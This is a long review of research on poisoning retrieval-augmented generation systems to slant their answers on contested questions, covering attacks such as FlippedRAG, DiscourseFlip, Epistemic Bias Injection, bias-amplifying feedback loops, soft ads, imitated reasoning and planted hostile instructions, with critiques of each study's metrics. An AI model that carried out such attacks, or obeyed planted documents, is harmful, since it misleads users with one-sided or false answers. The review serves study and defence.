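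A simpler method came fairly close to both. Chen and colleagues had a language model write background documents supporting the desired view, without adding anything to raise their rank. These documents moved 40 per cent of the answers (12 topics) towards support and 37 per cent (11 topics) towards opposition, compared with 16 topics for FlippedRAG in its main results. Someone who could publish one-sided pages on the right subject could therefore achieve most of the effect without knowing anything about retrievers.

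### Topic-FlipRAG and a set of related questions

People usually ask about a subject in several ways. A resident might ask whether the congestion charge is fair, whether it would clear the roads, or how it would affect small shops. A document altered to rank well for the first question may not appear for the other two. In Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues try to make each document rank well across a set of questions, and average the attacker's objective over the set.

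The attack has two stages. First, a language model lists the points central to the questions, checks which ones a document lacks, and adds the missing ones by replacing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. Then the attacker uses a public ranking model to find a short addition that raises the document's average relevance to all the questions.

The first stage has three constraints. The amount of editing may not exceed 0.2, so roughly four fifths of the text stays the same. The edited version must score at least 0.85 for similarity in meaning to the original. It must also keep the stance the attacker wants, because Gong and colleagues found that the language model's edits drifted towards neutrality without this control. These constraints make the edited document look like an ordinary revision, but the second stage then adds its own wording.

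The test again used the ProCon topics. GPT-4o wrote 40 questions about each topic, and Gong and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They then made the test harder by altering the five documents that ranked lowest for the questions. The system passed three documents to one of two small open models, Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5.

Gong and colleagues also report an ASV, but they use the absolute size of each change and ignore its direction. In the example of the six transport measures, this would raise the ASV from 0.83 to 1.17, because the movement against the attacker on cycle lanes would be added instead of subtracted. Chance variation inflates such a figure, so they also measured the ASV without an attack, which was 0.24 to 0.25. With Topic-FlipRAG it was 0.48 to 0.50. About half of the movement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the remaining 0.24 to 0.26 amounts to about one step for every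 four questions. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, added 0.09 to 0.14.

Subtracting the score without an attack gives the following increases for each subject area.

| Subject area | Llama 3.1, against | Llama 3.1, for | Qwen2.5, against | Qwen2.5, for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and environment | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Government and politics | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
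| Society and culture | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

With both models, answers on government and politics moved further when the target stance was support, while answers on health, the environment, society and culture moved further when the target was opposition. Education had the lowest figure in the table, 0.12, but only with Llama 3.1, so the subject alone does not explain it. The available documents and each model's leanings could both contribute.

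The two stages worked much better together than separately. In a test with Llama 3.1, the first stage alone raised the ASV by 0.10 over the unattacked system, the second alone by 0.12, and both together by 0.37. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues' separate conditions for retrieval and generation. When Gong and colleagues altered the five highest-ranked documents instead of the five lowest, the ASV rose by 0.44.

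### DiscourseFlip and a network of neighbouring questions

An attacker can also influence opinion on a subject through questions that do not mention it directly. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to spread the view that the stock market is in an AI bubble. He slants answers about Microsoft's shares, the return on investment in AI, and the dot-com crash, rather than answers about whether there is a bubble. The car-park company could similarly target seemingly separate questions about delivery costs, bus fares and parking for nurses on night shifts.

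The attacker can plant only a few documents, so each should affect questions that the others do not reach. Let N be the set of questions around the main topic and P the set of planted documents. For each document p, let S(p) be the questions for which p reaches the model and moves the answer to the wanted stance. The attacker chooses P to maximise

coverage = |union of S(p) over all p in P| / |N|

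The vertical bars mean the number of questions in a set, and the union counts each question once, however many documents affect it. Suppose N contains eight questions, and the company has drafted three pages but can publish only two. Page A would move the answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and 4, page B those to questions 3, 4 and 5, and page C those to questions 6 and 7. Pages A and B together cover five questions, or 62.5 per cent. A and C cover six, or 75 per cent, although C alone covers fewer questions than B.

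Finding the best set is computationally intractable with hundreds of questions and no limit on what a page might contain, and the attacker does not know S(p) in advance. Gong and colleagues therefore approximate the best set. Their software groups questions whose search results overlap or whose subjects are logically connected, and drafts a document for one central group. A stand-in model then answers the questions from that document alone, and the software revises the text and extends it to neighbouring groups as long as enough of the answers take the intended stance. The next document starts from a group that the earlier ones have not covered.

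They built networks around 40 topics in politics, sport, entertainment and society, with 5,843 questions in total, about 146 per topic. The corpus consisted of 679,402 passages from web searches. The attacker planted ten documents per topic, and the system passed five documents to Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of results across both models and both target stances.

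| Retriever | Attack | Questions for which a planted document reached the model | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | DiscourseFlip | 39–44% | 27–33% |
| DPR | DiscourseFlip | 21–23% | 14–18% |
| Qwen-Embedding | DiscourseFlip | 13–16% | 12–14% |
| Qwen-Embedding | PoisonedRAG | 0.8–1.4% | 4.5–5.9% |
| Qwen-Embedding | Topic-FlipRAG | 0.7–1.0% | 4.5–5.8% |

At 33 per cent coverage, ten documents moved the answers to about 47 questions on an average topic, or nearly five questions per document. Gong and colleagues report that the attack used 6.8 documents per 100 questions, but they count every question in the network. The attacker needed at least 21 documents for every 100 answers that moved. Coverage with the Qwen-Embedding retriever was less than half of what it was with BGE.

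The planted documents cannot account for the results in the last two rows of the table. PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG got a planted document to the model for about 1 per cent of the questions, yet around 5 per cent of the answers moved towards the attacker's side. This is possible because the reported coverage, unlike the coverage in the formula, counts every answer that moved in that direction, whether or not the model had read a planted document. The ASV in these cases was close to zero, so about as many answers must have moved the other way.

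This suggests a noise floor of 4 to 6 per cent. The cause is uncertain. Gong and colleagues set the answering models to avoid random choices, so a model that received the same five documents should have given the same answer. The model that judged the stance may have labelled similar answers differently, or some randomness may have remained in the answers. The noise probably affects DiscourseFlip's results too. With Qwen-Embedding and a target of opposition, its coverage was 13.7 per cent, slightly more than the 13.4 per cent of questions for which a planted document reached the model. Subtracting 5 points as a rough correction leaves coverage of 22 to 28 per cent with BGE and 7 to 9 per cent with Qwen-Embedding.

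Another result suggests considerable movement away from the target stance. With BGE, Qwen3 and a target of support, coverage was 27 per cent but the ASV was only 7.5 per cent. Unless that figure is a misprint, answers must have moved at least 12 steps away from support for every 100 questions, whether the ASV is a percentage of one step or of the full two-step scale.

Some of the published coverage figures also conflict. With BGE and Llama 3.1, and opposition as the target, Topic-FlipRAG covers 12.8 per cent of the questions in the main results but 20.3 per cent in the breakdown by subject area. The higher figure is probably right, because it matches the weighted average of the four areas. If so, DiscourseFlip covers 1.6 times as many questions as Topic-FlipRAG, not 2.5 times. DiscourseFlip's coverage of political topics is 27.7 per cent in the breakdown and 52.6 per cent in a test of the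 attack's components, but only the lower figure fits the overall result.

The comparison with PoisonedRAG also favours DiscourseFlip, the newer attack. All ten of PoisonedRAG's documents opened with the question about the main topic, so they were unlikely to be retrieved for the neighbouring questions, which DiscourseFlip was designed to target.

### When the score measures tone

The paper by Chen and colleagues and both papers by Gong and colleagues come from overlapping teams based at Wuhan University. Hu and colleagues, who work elsewhere, compared FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG with their own attack, Confundo, and found that the two older attacks had almost no effect.

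Confundo is a small language model that Hu and colleagues trained to write planted texts. They rewarded texts that ranked well, produced the intended answer, read fluently, and still worked when someone reworded the question or the software cut the text in two. For opinions, they used questions from ProCon and tried to make the answers negative. Without an attack, 6 per cent of the answers from a system using Qwen3 were negative. Confundo raised this to 60 per cent, while FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG reached at most 10 per cent.

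Hu and colleagues' classifier judged sentiment, which is how positive or negative the wording sounds, rather than stance, so these results do not necessarily contradict the OMSR of 30 to 57 per cent that Chen and colleagues report. Tone and stance often agree. In the example Hu and colleagues print, which asks whether AI benefits humanity, an answer that says no is likely to sound negative. But an answer can support the congestion charge in grim language about children with asthma, or oppose it with a cheerful account of busy shops, and a sentiment classifier might place both on the wrong side. FlippedRAG could therefore move an answer from support to opposition without making it sound more negative, and this test would record no effect.

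The measure also suits Confundo. During training, Hu and colleagues rewarded it for producing answers with the chosen sentiment. They used a different classifier for the test, which avoids the most direct form of circularity, but both classifiers measure sentiment. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, by contrast, were designed to change stance. The experiment covers only one direction, so it does not show whether Confundo can make answers more favourable.

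Part of the gap may still reflect a real weakness in the older attacks. Hu and colleagues divided documents into chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. FlippedRAG adds its wording at the beginning of a document, so if the document is split into several chunks, only the first contains that wording, and the arguments in later chunks get no help in the ranking. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older attacks' texts may not have reached the model, or may have had little influence on it when they did. Scoring the same answers for both stance and sentiment would show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

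### Can a language model judge stance reliably?

Every OMSR, ASV and coverage figure above depends on a language model's judgement of each answer's content. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, citing its size, but do not compare its labels with those of human readers. Gong and colleagues also cite its size as their reason for using it with Topic-FlipRAG, and they used another Qwen model for DiscourseFlip. If these models share a bias, such as labelling a list of drawbacks as opposition, all three sets of results contain the same error.

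Labelling errors at the edge of the neutral category would distort the results most, because most of FlippedRAG's successes were probably single steps, and every single step enters or leaves that category. An answer that gives three arguments for the congestion charge and one against could reasonably count as neutral or supportive. If the attack adds one more favourable argument, the label may change even though a reader would hardly notice the difference. An already supportive answer, however, may become far more one-sided and still score 2.

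Stance is also harder to judge in DiscourseFlip, because its questions are only indirectly related to the opinion the attacker wants to influence. It is fairly clear when an answer supports a congestion charge, but less clear when the answer is about bus fares. The probe questions are about, for example, whether something is reasonable or how people see it, and many sensible answers take no side on the main topic. Two careful readers might disagree about the stance of these answers more often than about that of a direct answer.

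Researchers could check the scores with fairly little effort. Several people could label a sample of answers without knowing which came from the attacked system, and their agreement with one another would give a standard for the judge's agreement with them. Running the judge twice on identical answers would show how much of the noise comes from the judge. Repeating the unattacked condition many times would give a better estimate of chance variation than the single repetition in the FlippedRAG experiment.

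Even with a perfect judge, FlippedRAG's results would carry considerable uncertainty because they rest on 30 topics. If these were a random sample of contested questions, 16 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36 and 70 per cent. The breakdown by subject is even less certain, since the percentages that Chen and colleagues report for education are consistent with a group of only seven topics, where a single answer changes the rate by 14 points. DiscourseFlip uses 5,843 questions, but they cluster around 40 topics and share planted documents within each topic, so they are not independent tests.

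### Small models and credulous instructions

The models that answered the questions are far behind the leading systems of 2026. All except Mixtral have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the DiscourseFlip experiments, the system prompt also made the models more likely to accept false or one-sided claims. It told them to answer only from the retrieved documents and to treat these as absolute truth, even where they conflicted with the models' training. Gong and colleagues also cite "abliterated" versions of both models, which developers have altered to refuse less often. A commercial assistant has different instructions and may raise objections based on its training, as in the earlier shopkeepers example. The coverage figures may therefore be too high for such a system.

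More capable models are not necessarily safer. Chen and colleagues found a lower OMSR with Vicuna than with Llama-3 or Mixtral in most settings, and attribute this to Vicuna's weaker ability to follow instructions. A model that makes better use of its documents may also reproduce more of their slant, but a more capable model may be better at detecting that all its sources favor one side.

Hu and colleagues tested a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only with false facts. Confundo succeeded on 86 to 92 per cent of the questions across all the models they tried. That result is hard to apply to opinions, because a model has little training data that contradicts a planted claim about an obscure detail, whereas its training data probably includes thousands of arguments about abortion or school discipline.

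## Slanting an answer with true statements

True statements can mislead readers who assume they are seeing a fair sample of the facts. Suppose a neighbouring city introduced a congestion charge last year and then surveyed 200 shops. Trade fell in 60, rose in 30, and stayed the same in 110. The car-park company can use this survey against the charge in its own city without publishing a false sentence.

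### Five ways to mislead with accurate facts

The simplest way is to select which true statements to publish. The company interviews several owners from the 60 shops that lost trade and publishes what they say. If a model retrieves three of these interviews, nothing in them indicates that most shops lost no trade.

A true statement can mislead by leaving out context. "Sixty of 200 shops lost trade in the first year of the charge" sounds like strong evidence against the charge. If 58 of the same shops had also lost trade the year before, when there was no charge, the statement is still true but is hardly evidence against the charge.

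A page can also give all the figures and still mislead through emphasis, for example with nine paragraphs about closing-down sales and one sentence at the end about the other 140 shops. The software may cut that sentence off when it divides the page into chunks, or the model may drop it when it summarizes the page.

Framing can change the impression a single figure gives. For example, "Nearly a third of shops lost trade" and "seven in ten shops kept or increased their trade" describe the same survey result.

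Repetition makes one piece of evidence look like several. If five websites describe the same survey in different words, a reader may think there were five surveys. In a RAG system, five such pages can also fill every place in the top-k, leaving no room for other facts.

### How Epistemic Bias Injection works

Wu and Saxena's attack, Epistemic Bias Injection (EBI), mainly combines selection with repetition. The attacker picks a question and adds passages to the corpus. He cannot see the retriever, the existing documents or the model's parameters. Unlike the attacker in FlippedRAG, he does not need to query the system to train a stand-in for the retriever.

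The attacker first has a language model write eight persuasive passages on the question, each from a different viewpoint. He converts them into vectors with a public encoder and finds the direction in which they differ most. He takes the passage at one end of that direction as the seed, has the model write ten more passages that match its stance and intensity, and adds these ten to the corpus. They need no added wording to rank well because they answer the question directly. Wu and Saxena also cite earlier findings that retrievers tend to favour text written by language models.

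A passage's position along the chosen direction is its polarization score (PS):

PS(d) = u · E(d)

E(d) is the vector of passage d, and u is a vector of length one. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the u for which the scores of the eight passages have the greatest variance. The effect of an attack is the distance between the scores of the answers with and without it:

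PS shift = |PS(y′) − PS(y)|

Suppose the company has four drafts about the congestion charge, with made-up vectors of two numbers.

| Draft | Vector | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | (0.98, 0.36) | +0.30 |
| Mildly for | (0.86, 0.52) | +0.10 |
| Mildly against | (0.74, 0.68) | −0.10 |
| Strongly against | (0.62, 0.84) | −0.30 |

The four points lie on a straight line, so u points along it and equals (0.6, −0.8). The first draft scores 0.6 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.30. The company uses the fourth draft as its seed. If the answer's vector is (0.84, 0.58) without the attack and (0.70, 0.70) with it, the PS falls from 0.04 to −0.14, a shift of 0.18.

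The method does not need drafts to be labelled for or against, but this makes the score hard to interpret, because the direction of greatest difference may not be stance. If some drafts had been about shops and others about air quality, u might have separated the two subjects, and the PS would then measure a change of subject. Wu and Saxena report that in practice the direction separates the most contentious viewpoints. Zero is also not necessarily neutral, because the formula does not subtract the average score of the drafts, and it is neutral in the example only because the numbers were chosen that way.

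### How far the answers moved

The main test used WIKI-BALANCE, a collection of 452 open questions and 4,662 related Wikipedia pages. The system passed five passages to the model. The table comes from the version of the paper titled *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*. "Positive" and "negative" are the two ends of the scale. The shifts are percentages of the average absolute PS without an attack, which was 0.044 for retrieved passages and 0.060 for answers.

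| Planted passages | Direction | Share of the five places | PS shift, retrieved passages | PS shift, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 19% | 57% | 67% |
| 1 | positive | 20% | 75% | 92% |
| 5 | negative | 93% | 257% | 125% |
| 5 | positive | 92% | 357% | 203% |
| 10 | negative | 98% | 257% | 132% |
| 10 | positive | 97% | 357% | 203% |

A single planted passage can fill at most 20 per cent of the places, so the retriever almost always selected it. With five or ten planted passages, the model received little except variations on one seed text.

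The percentages are large partly because the starting values are small. With ten planted passages, the answers moved by 0.08 in the negative direction and 0.12 in the positive, on a scale that in principle runs from −1 to 1. The answers moved 70 to 78 per cent as far as the retrieved passages did. It is unclear how large a change of opinion this represents, because a shift in PS cannot be converted into steps between opposing, neutral and supporting.

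The shift is measured without regard to direction, like the ASV in the Topic-FlipRAG experiment, so part of the 67 per cent for a single passage may be due to chance. The increase from one planted passage to five is better evidence that the attack works.

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the planted passages and answered these questions. That could have made the passages unusually persuasive to it, but Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, showed comparable shifts. Wu and Saxena conclude that models are similarly vulnerable regardless of size or architecture, which is a broad claim to base on three models. Their prompt, which told the model to think critically and form its own conclusion instead of summarising the passages, may also have contributed. This instruction could help a model question its sources, but it also discourages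 an answer that sets out both sides.

Shifts were smaller on two other datasets, one of Reddit conversations and one adapted from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Wu and Saxena had ChatGPT rewrite some of these as open questions. For example, it turned a question about whether two film-makers had the same nationality into one about how their backgrounds shaped their films. The new question has many possible answers but no obvious sides, so a PS shift on it probably reflects a change of theme.

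Wu and Saxena tested EBI against several retrieval methods but did not run earlier attacks alongside it, so they do not establish whether EBI or Topic-FlipRAG moves answers further. They compare only the two attacks' passages. About three quarters of EBI's passages were both more relevant and more extreme than all the ordinary ones, while Topic-FlipRAG's better-informed attacker can meet both conditions more precisely. Wu and Saxena argue that EBI's imprecision makes it harder to filter out, because its passages overlap with ordinary ones.

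### Were the planted passages true?

Wu and Saxena describe the passages as factually correct and attribute this to their instructions to the model. However, in the prompt they print, they ask for a persuasive article that matches the seed's stance and strength. Neither that prompt nor the one for the eight original passages mentions accuracy.

Their evidence is a test with WikiCheck, a program that compares one sentence at a time with Wikipedia. It could not classify about 70 per cent of the sentences. Of the rest, it marked 73 per cent as supported in passages planted for one direction of the attack, 79 per cent in those for the other, and 63 per cent in ordinary passages. If these results are taken at face value, more than a fifth of the checkable sentences in the planted passages were false.

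The program is probably too unreliable to show that the planted passages are true. It checked sentences against Wikipedia, yet it rejected 37 per cent of the checkable sentences in the ordinary passages, which came from Wikipedia. Wu and Saxena explain that some claims are valid only in the context of their passage and fail when checked alone. The test supports their practical point that this program cannot pick out the planted passages, but false statements may still have caused some of the change in the answers.

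### Feeding biased answers back into the corpus

In EBI, the attacker writes all the passages in advance. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also turns the system's own answers into new documents. The Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) aims to strengthen prejudice about groups such as women, disabled people and the elderly. A language model drafts the first documents, and drafts score higher if they seem credible, appear authoritative and produce the biased answer. The drafts can contain false statements, and they cite studies that do not exist to appear authoritative.

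The loop then runs as follows:

1. The system retrieves a planted document and answers a question.
2. The attacker checks whether the answer expresses prejudice against the target group.
3. If it does, he extracts the biased claim and writes a new document from it.
4. The new document gets a weight that rises with the strength of the bias, so that the system is more likely to retrieve it.
5. The document joins the corpus, and the next answer may draw on it.

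The attacker in this design moves the vectors of his documents towards the question's vector, places the documents first in the index, and controls how the prompt presents them to the model. Someone with that much access is close to running the system, so the results are weak evidence of what an outsider who can only publish documents could achieve.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Each question has three options: a member of the protected group, someone outside it, and "can't be determined". A positive question asks about a favourable trait, such as who is good at mathematics, and a negative one about an unfavourable trait. The main measure is

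bias selection rate = (questions on which the model picks the stereotyped option) / (all questions)

The table gives this rate for the gender questions, before and after the attack.

| Model | Positive questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% → 80% | 33% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% → 60% | 33% → 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5% → 53% | 50% → 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% → 80% | 40% → 60% |

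On the disability questions, the rate rose by 20 to 53 percentage points. Wang and colleagues divide the rate after the attack by the rate before it and call the result the bias amplification factor. This factor reached 8.9 for Qwen on positive questions about disability, where the rate rose from 7 to 60 per cent.

These figures probably rest on very few questions. Wang and colleagues do not report how many they used, but nearly all the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 questions per group. In that case, a rise from 33 to 80 per cent is an increase from five answers to twelve, and the factor of 8.9 comes from an increase from one answer to nine.

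The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the feedback loop. Wang and colleagues present a formula in which bias accumulates with each round, but they report no round-by-round measurements and do not test the same attack without feedback. They compare BRRA with prompt injection, which produced the stereotyped answer on 75 per cent of positive and 74 per cent of negative gender questions, compared with 80 per cent for BRRA. This small lead is uncertain because the published amplification factors for the positive questions imply different rates before the attack, 50 per cent in the prompt-injection test and 33 per cent in the BRRA test, although both used the same model.

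### Prejudice about groups and stance on a policy

Many BBQ questions have a single correct answer, unlike a question about a congestion charge. If the text gives no information about which of two people is good at mathematics, the correct answer is "can't be determined", and choosing the man is an error. In that respect, BRRA resembles factual fabrication more than opinion manipulation.

The remedies differ too. An operator can make a slanted answer about the charge more useful to the resident by adding the missing arguments. Pairing each document that disparages women's mathematical ability with one that praises it would not help in the same way, because the model would still be using a person's sex to judge her ability, and debating whether to presume her incompetent is insulting even when the debate is balanced.

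An attacker can still use prejudice to change a stance. The car-park company might publish accurate stories about elderly drivers who could not work out how to pay the charge. These could turn answers against the charge and also make the system more likely to describe old people as confused. A stance score would measure only the change in answers about the charge.

### Advertisements inside useful text

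A commercial attacker may only want a product mentioned. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls an advertisement worked into otherwise useful text a "soft ad". Some of the paper's advertisements are just inserted sentences, while others place the product beside an authority, such as a government body. Suppose a news report says that the transport ministry advises visitors to park at the edge of the city, and someone adds that a parking company's garages have spaces there. Both sentences may be true, but a model could combine them into an answer that makes the ministry seem to recommend the company.

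SafeRAG contains 100 questions based on Chinese news reports from August and September 2024. In the soft-ad task, annotators chose a passage that helped answer the question and added an advertisement by hand. The model normally received two passages, one of which contained the advertisement. Liang and colleagues measured how much of the advertisement's key wording appeared in the answer. In their check, this measure agreed fully with human judgements.

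The advertisements appeared in the answers no matter where in the process the researchers inserted them. The effect was strongest when they put the passage directly into the text the model read, and weakest when they put it in the corpus, where the retriever still had to select it. Across the benchmark's four attacks combined, some smaller models were safer than the GPT models and DeepSeek, perhaps because stronger models are more sensitive to what they read.

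*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the small sample and the restriction to Chinese as limitations. The score also records only whether the advertisement appears, not whether the claims about the product are true or whether a reader would take the mention as advice.

### When the evidence itself is one-sided

An answer that leans heavily to one side may accurately reflect the evidence. The PS cannot show whether it does, because it measures where a text lies between viewpoints, not which viewpoint the evidence supports. Wu and Saxena could attribute the slant to an attack because they had planted the passages themselves. They cite an earlier definition of bias as a mismatch between what the system retrieves and the true distribution of content, but the operator of a real system does not know that distribution.

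They also suggest that the attack is limited where the facts are well established, because it is difficult to write accurate passages that depart far from the mainstream view. This is plausible, but settled questions are hard to separate from contested ones. For example, they chose vaccine safety as a contested question.

Suppose 20 cities have introduced a congestion charge and each has published one study of shop takings. The model receives four of the studies, and all four report a fall. Perhaps 18 of the 20 studies found a fall, or perhaps only these four did. If the four were a random draw, the probability that all of them report a fall would be

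- with 18 falls: (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.63
- with 4 falls: (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.0002

The four studies would then favour the first possibility by about 3,000 to 1. But if the company chose them because they report a fall, they were certain to report one under either possibility, so they give no reason to prefer either. The texts are the same whether chance or the company selected them, so reading them more closely will not show how they were selected.

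The most useful additional information is how many studies exist and how many of them found a fall. A review that searched for all the studies would provide this. Without such a review, an operator can check who published the four pages and whether the pages are independent of one another. The operator can also regenerate the answer from a copy of the corpus made before the pages appeared. If the slant disappears, it depended on those pages, although they may contain new and important evidence. BiasDef, the filter Wu and Saxena propose, uses none of this information because it filters passages only by their relevance and PS.

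The answer could still be right even if it were proven that the company selected the studies. If takings did fall in 18 of the 20 cities, the company's four studies show the correct overall trend, and an operator who removed them for being one-sided could make the answer less accurate.

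## Changing how the model weighs evidence and reasons

An attacker who cannot decide which documents reach the model may still influence how much weight it gives each one, using cues that have little to do with whether a claim is true. "Cognitive" here refers to measured behaviour, without assuming that the model has a mind. Researchers change a cue in the text and record how the answer, its confidence or the written reasoning changes.

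Bayes' rule provides a standard for how much evidence should count:

odds after = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

H is a hypothesis, such as "the charge harms shops", and E is the evidence. The fraction is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If a survey showing lost trade is three times as probable when the charge harms shops, someone who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1. If five websites report that same survey, the odds should still be 3 to 1. A model that treated the pages as five separate surveys would reach 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1.

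*From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which compares language models with this kind of standard, reports that supporting evidence raised confidence in the correct answer in every model and dataset it covered. This is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it and still change its confidence far too much, or respond to something that isn't evidence.

### Relevance, source labels and repetition

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes an early experiment on contested questions, such as whether a sweetener causes cancer. A model read two paragraphs from real web pages, one arguing for yes and one for no, and had to answer yes or no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers edited paragraphs and compared the effect with that of a control edit, which only thanked the reader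 at the end. Adding a statement that the text addressed the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or confident wording, which might impress a person, made no difference or lowered it.

Relevance may therefore help an attacker both in the ranking and when the model chooses between documents. Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each paragraph's persuasiveness, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models followed. However, the models date from 2023, and the experiment could not show whether the source of a claim matters because the paragraphs came without web addresses or publication dates.

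Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 openly available models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, with both versions equally plausible, and attributed them to invented sources. Their measure compares the probability that a model gives to answer A with and without the source labels:

source preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

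If a model gives the transport office's figure a probability of 0.50 when neither figure has a source, and 0.70 when both do, its preference for the office is +0.20.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies most and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to both of the other source types. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's academic title, age or sex had only a weak effect.

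Preferring an official statistic to an anonymous post is usually sensible, but the models gave more weight to claims attributed to agencies that did not exist. The label was only text, so an attacker could write an official-sounding attribution into a page and get the same effect, unless the system checks where the page came from.

Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. This is a clearer case of distorted weighing, like counting one survey five times. The models also did not reliably recognise when they had no grounds for a choice. Two models with 32 billion parameters were given conflicting facts without sources and the option "can't be answered". Qwen2.5 gave that option a probability of 59 per cent, but OLMo-2 gave it only 0.2 per cent.

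### Consensus, authority and order

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models as judges. In four datasets, the model had to pick the response that people had preferred from a pair. In another four, it had to pick the correct answer to a factual question from ten options. The researchers added a statement claiming falsely either that most people had chosen a wrong option or that an authority supported it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over each group of four datasets.

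| Model | Consensus, preferences | Consensus, facts | Authority, preferences | Authority, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| R1-70b (built from Llama 3.3) | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |

The false consensus had a large effect on preferences and almost none on facts, while the false authority did the reverse. One explanation is that the preference task is in effect a question about what people like. A statement about what most people chose would be good evidence for that if it were true, so a model that follows it may be giving it appropriate weight, even though the statement is false. Policy questions, such as whether a city should adopt a congestion charge, are different because the number of residents who oppose the charge does not settle whether it is a good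 idea. The experiment suggests that a claimed majority could change answers to such questions, but it included no policy questions or retrieved documents.

Small differences in the table mean little. Without any cue, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70 per cent on one preference dataset before the consensus test and 54 per cent on the same dataset before the authority test. Both reasoning models (R1-70b and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering) also have identical consensus results for history and psychology, which may be a copying error.

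The order of the responses also mattered. On the preference datasets, DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response 89 per cent of the time when it came second and 55 per cent when it came first. DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap, 81 against 70 per cent, and GPT-4o chose the better response slightly more often when it came first. If a RAG system lists documents by rank, an attacker who raises a page's rank also changes its position in the prompt, which could help or hinder the attack depending on the model.

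### Documents that imitate reasoning

A retrieved page can also contain what looks like a finished piece of reasoning, with a question, a discussion of evidence, apparent hesitation, and finally the attacker's answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that reasoning models tend to work through retrieved documents in a recognisable pattern. They had a language model write false answers in the same pattern, on the theory that the target model might treat the text as its own earlier reasoning. They extended the idea in *AdversarialCoT* (2026), where a second model reads each failed attempt and revises the planted document, for up to three rounds.

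Both papers report results for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason. The table shows the share of 100 factual questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted document | Ordinary model | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the other documents | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG | 58% | 51% |
| Imitated reasoning (2025) | 56% | 61% |
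| Imitated reasoning (2026), first draft | 53% | 56% |
| Imitated reasoning (2026), after revision | 72% | 74% |

The two older attacks did worse against the reasoning version, and imitated reasoning did slightly better. But with 100 questions, a gap of three or five points could easily be chance. The two models clearly differ only in the first row.

The advantage over PoisonedRAG is also uncertain. After revision, the 2026 attack led by 23 points on the reasoning version of the model. Before revision, it led by only five points there and did worse than PoisonedRAG on the ordinary version. Song and colleagues did not revise the older attacks, so much of the gain may come from revision rather than from imitating reasoning. A direct test would compare the same false claims, at the same length, with and without the appearance of reasoning.

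The revised documents succeeded on 52 to 80 per cent of the questions against three larger reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5), depending on the model and dataset. The first drafts succeeded on 21 to 47 per cent. When documents tailored to one model were used against another, the success rate fell in 15 of 18 cases, and in a few by more than half, so an attacker who doesn't know which model is in use would succeed less often.

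The attacks in both papers use cognitive means to make the model state an ordinary factual falsehood, such as the wrong name for a television cook's brother. Neither paper tests contested questions, and success rates on factual questions don't show how a model would handle them. If a page listed the arguments about the congestion charge, appeared to weigh them, and concluded that the costs to shops matter most, the model might adopt the page's weighing of the arguments along with its facts. Or it might compare the page with other documents and treat it as one opinion among several.

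### Emotional tone

Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlRAG*, try to make models give false answers or strongly negative ones. They call the second aim emotion manipulation. To achieve it, they plant instructions in documents telling the model to respond with hostility, then revise the wording so that the documents rank higher. They score each answer with a commercial sentiment tool from −1 (strongly negative) to +1 (strongly positive). The table compares CtrlRAG with the most negative result from four earlier attacks on the same model.

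| Model | CtrlRAG | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.57 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | +0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.68 | −0.37 |
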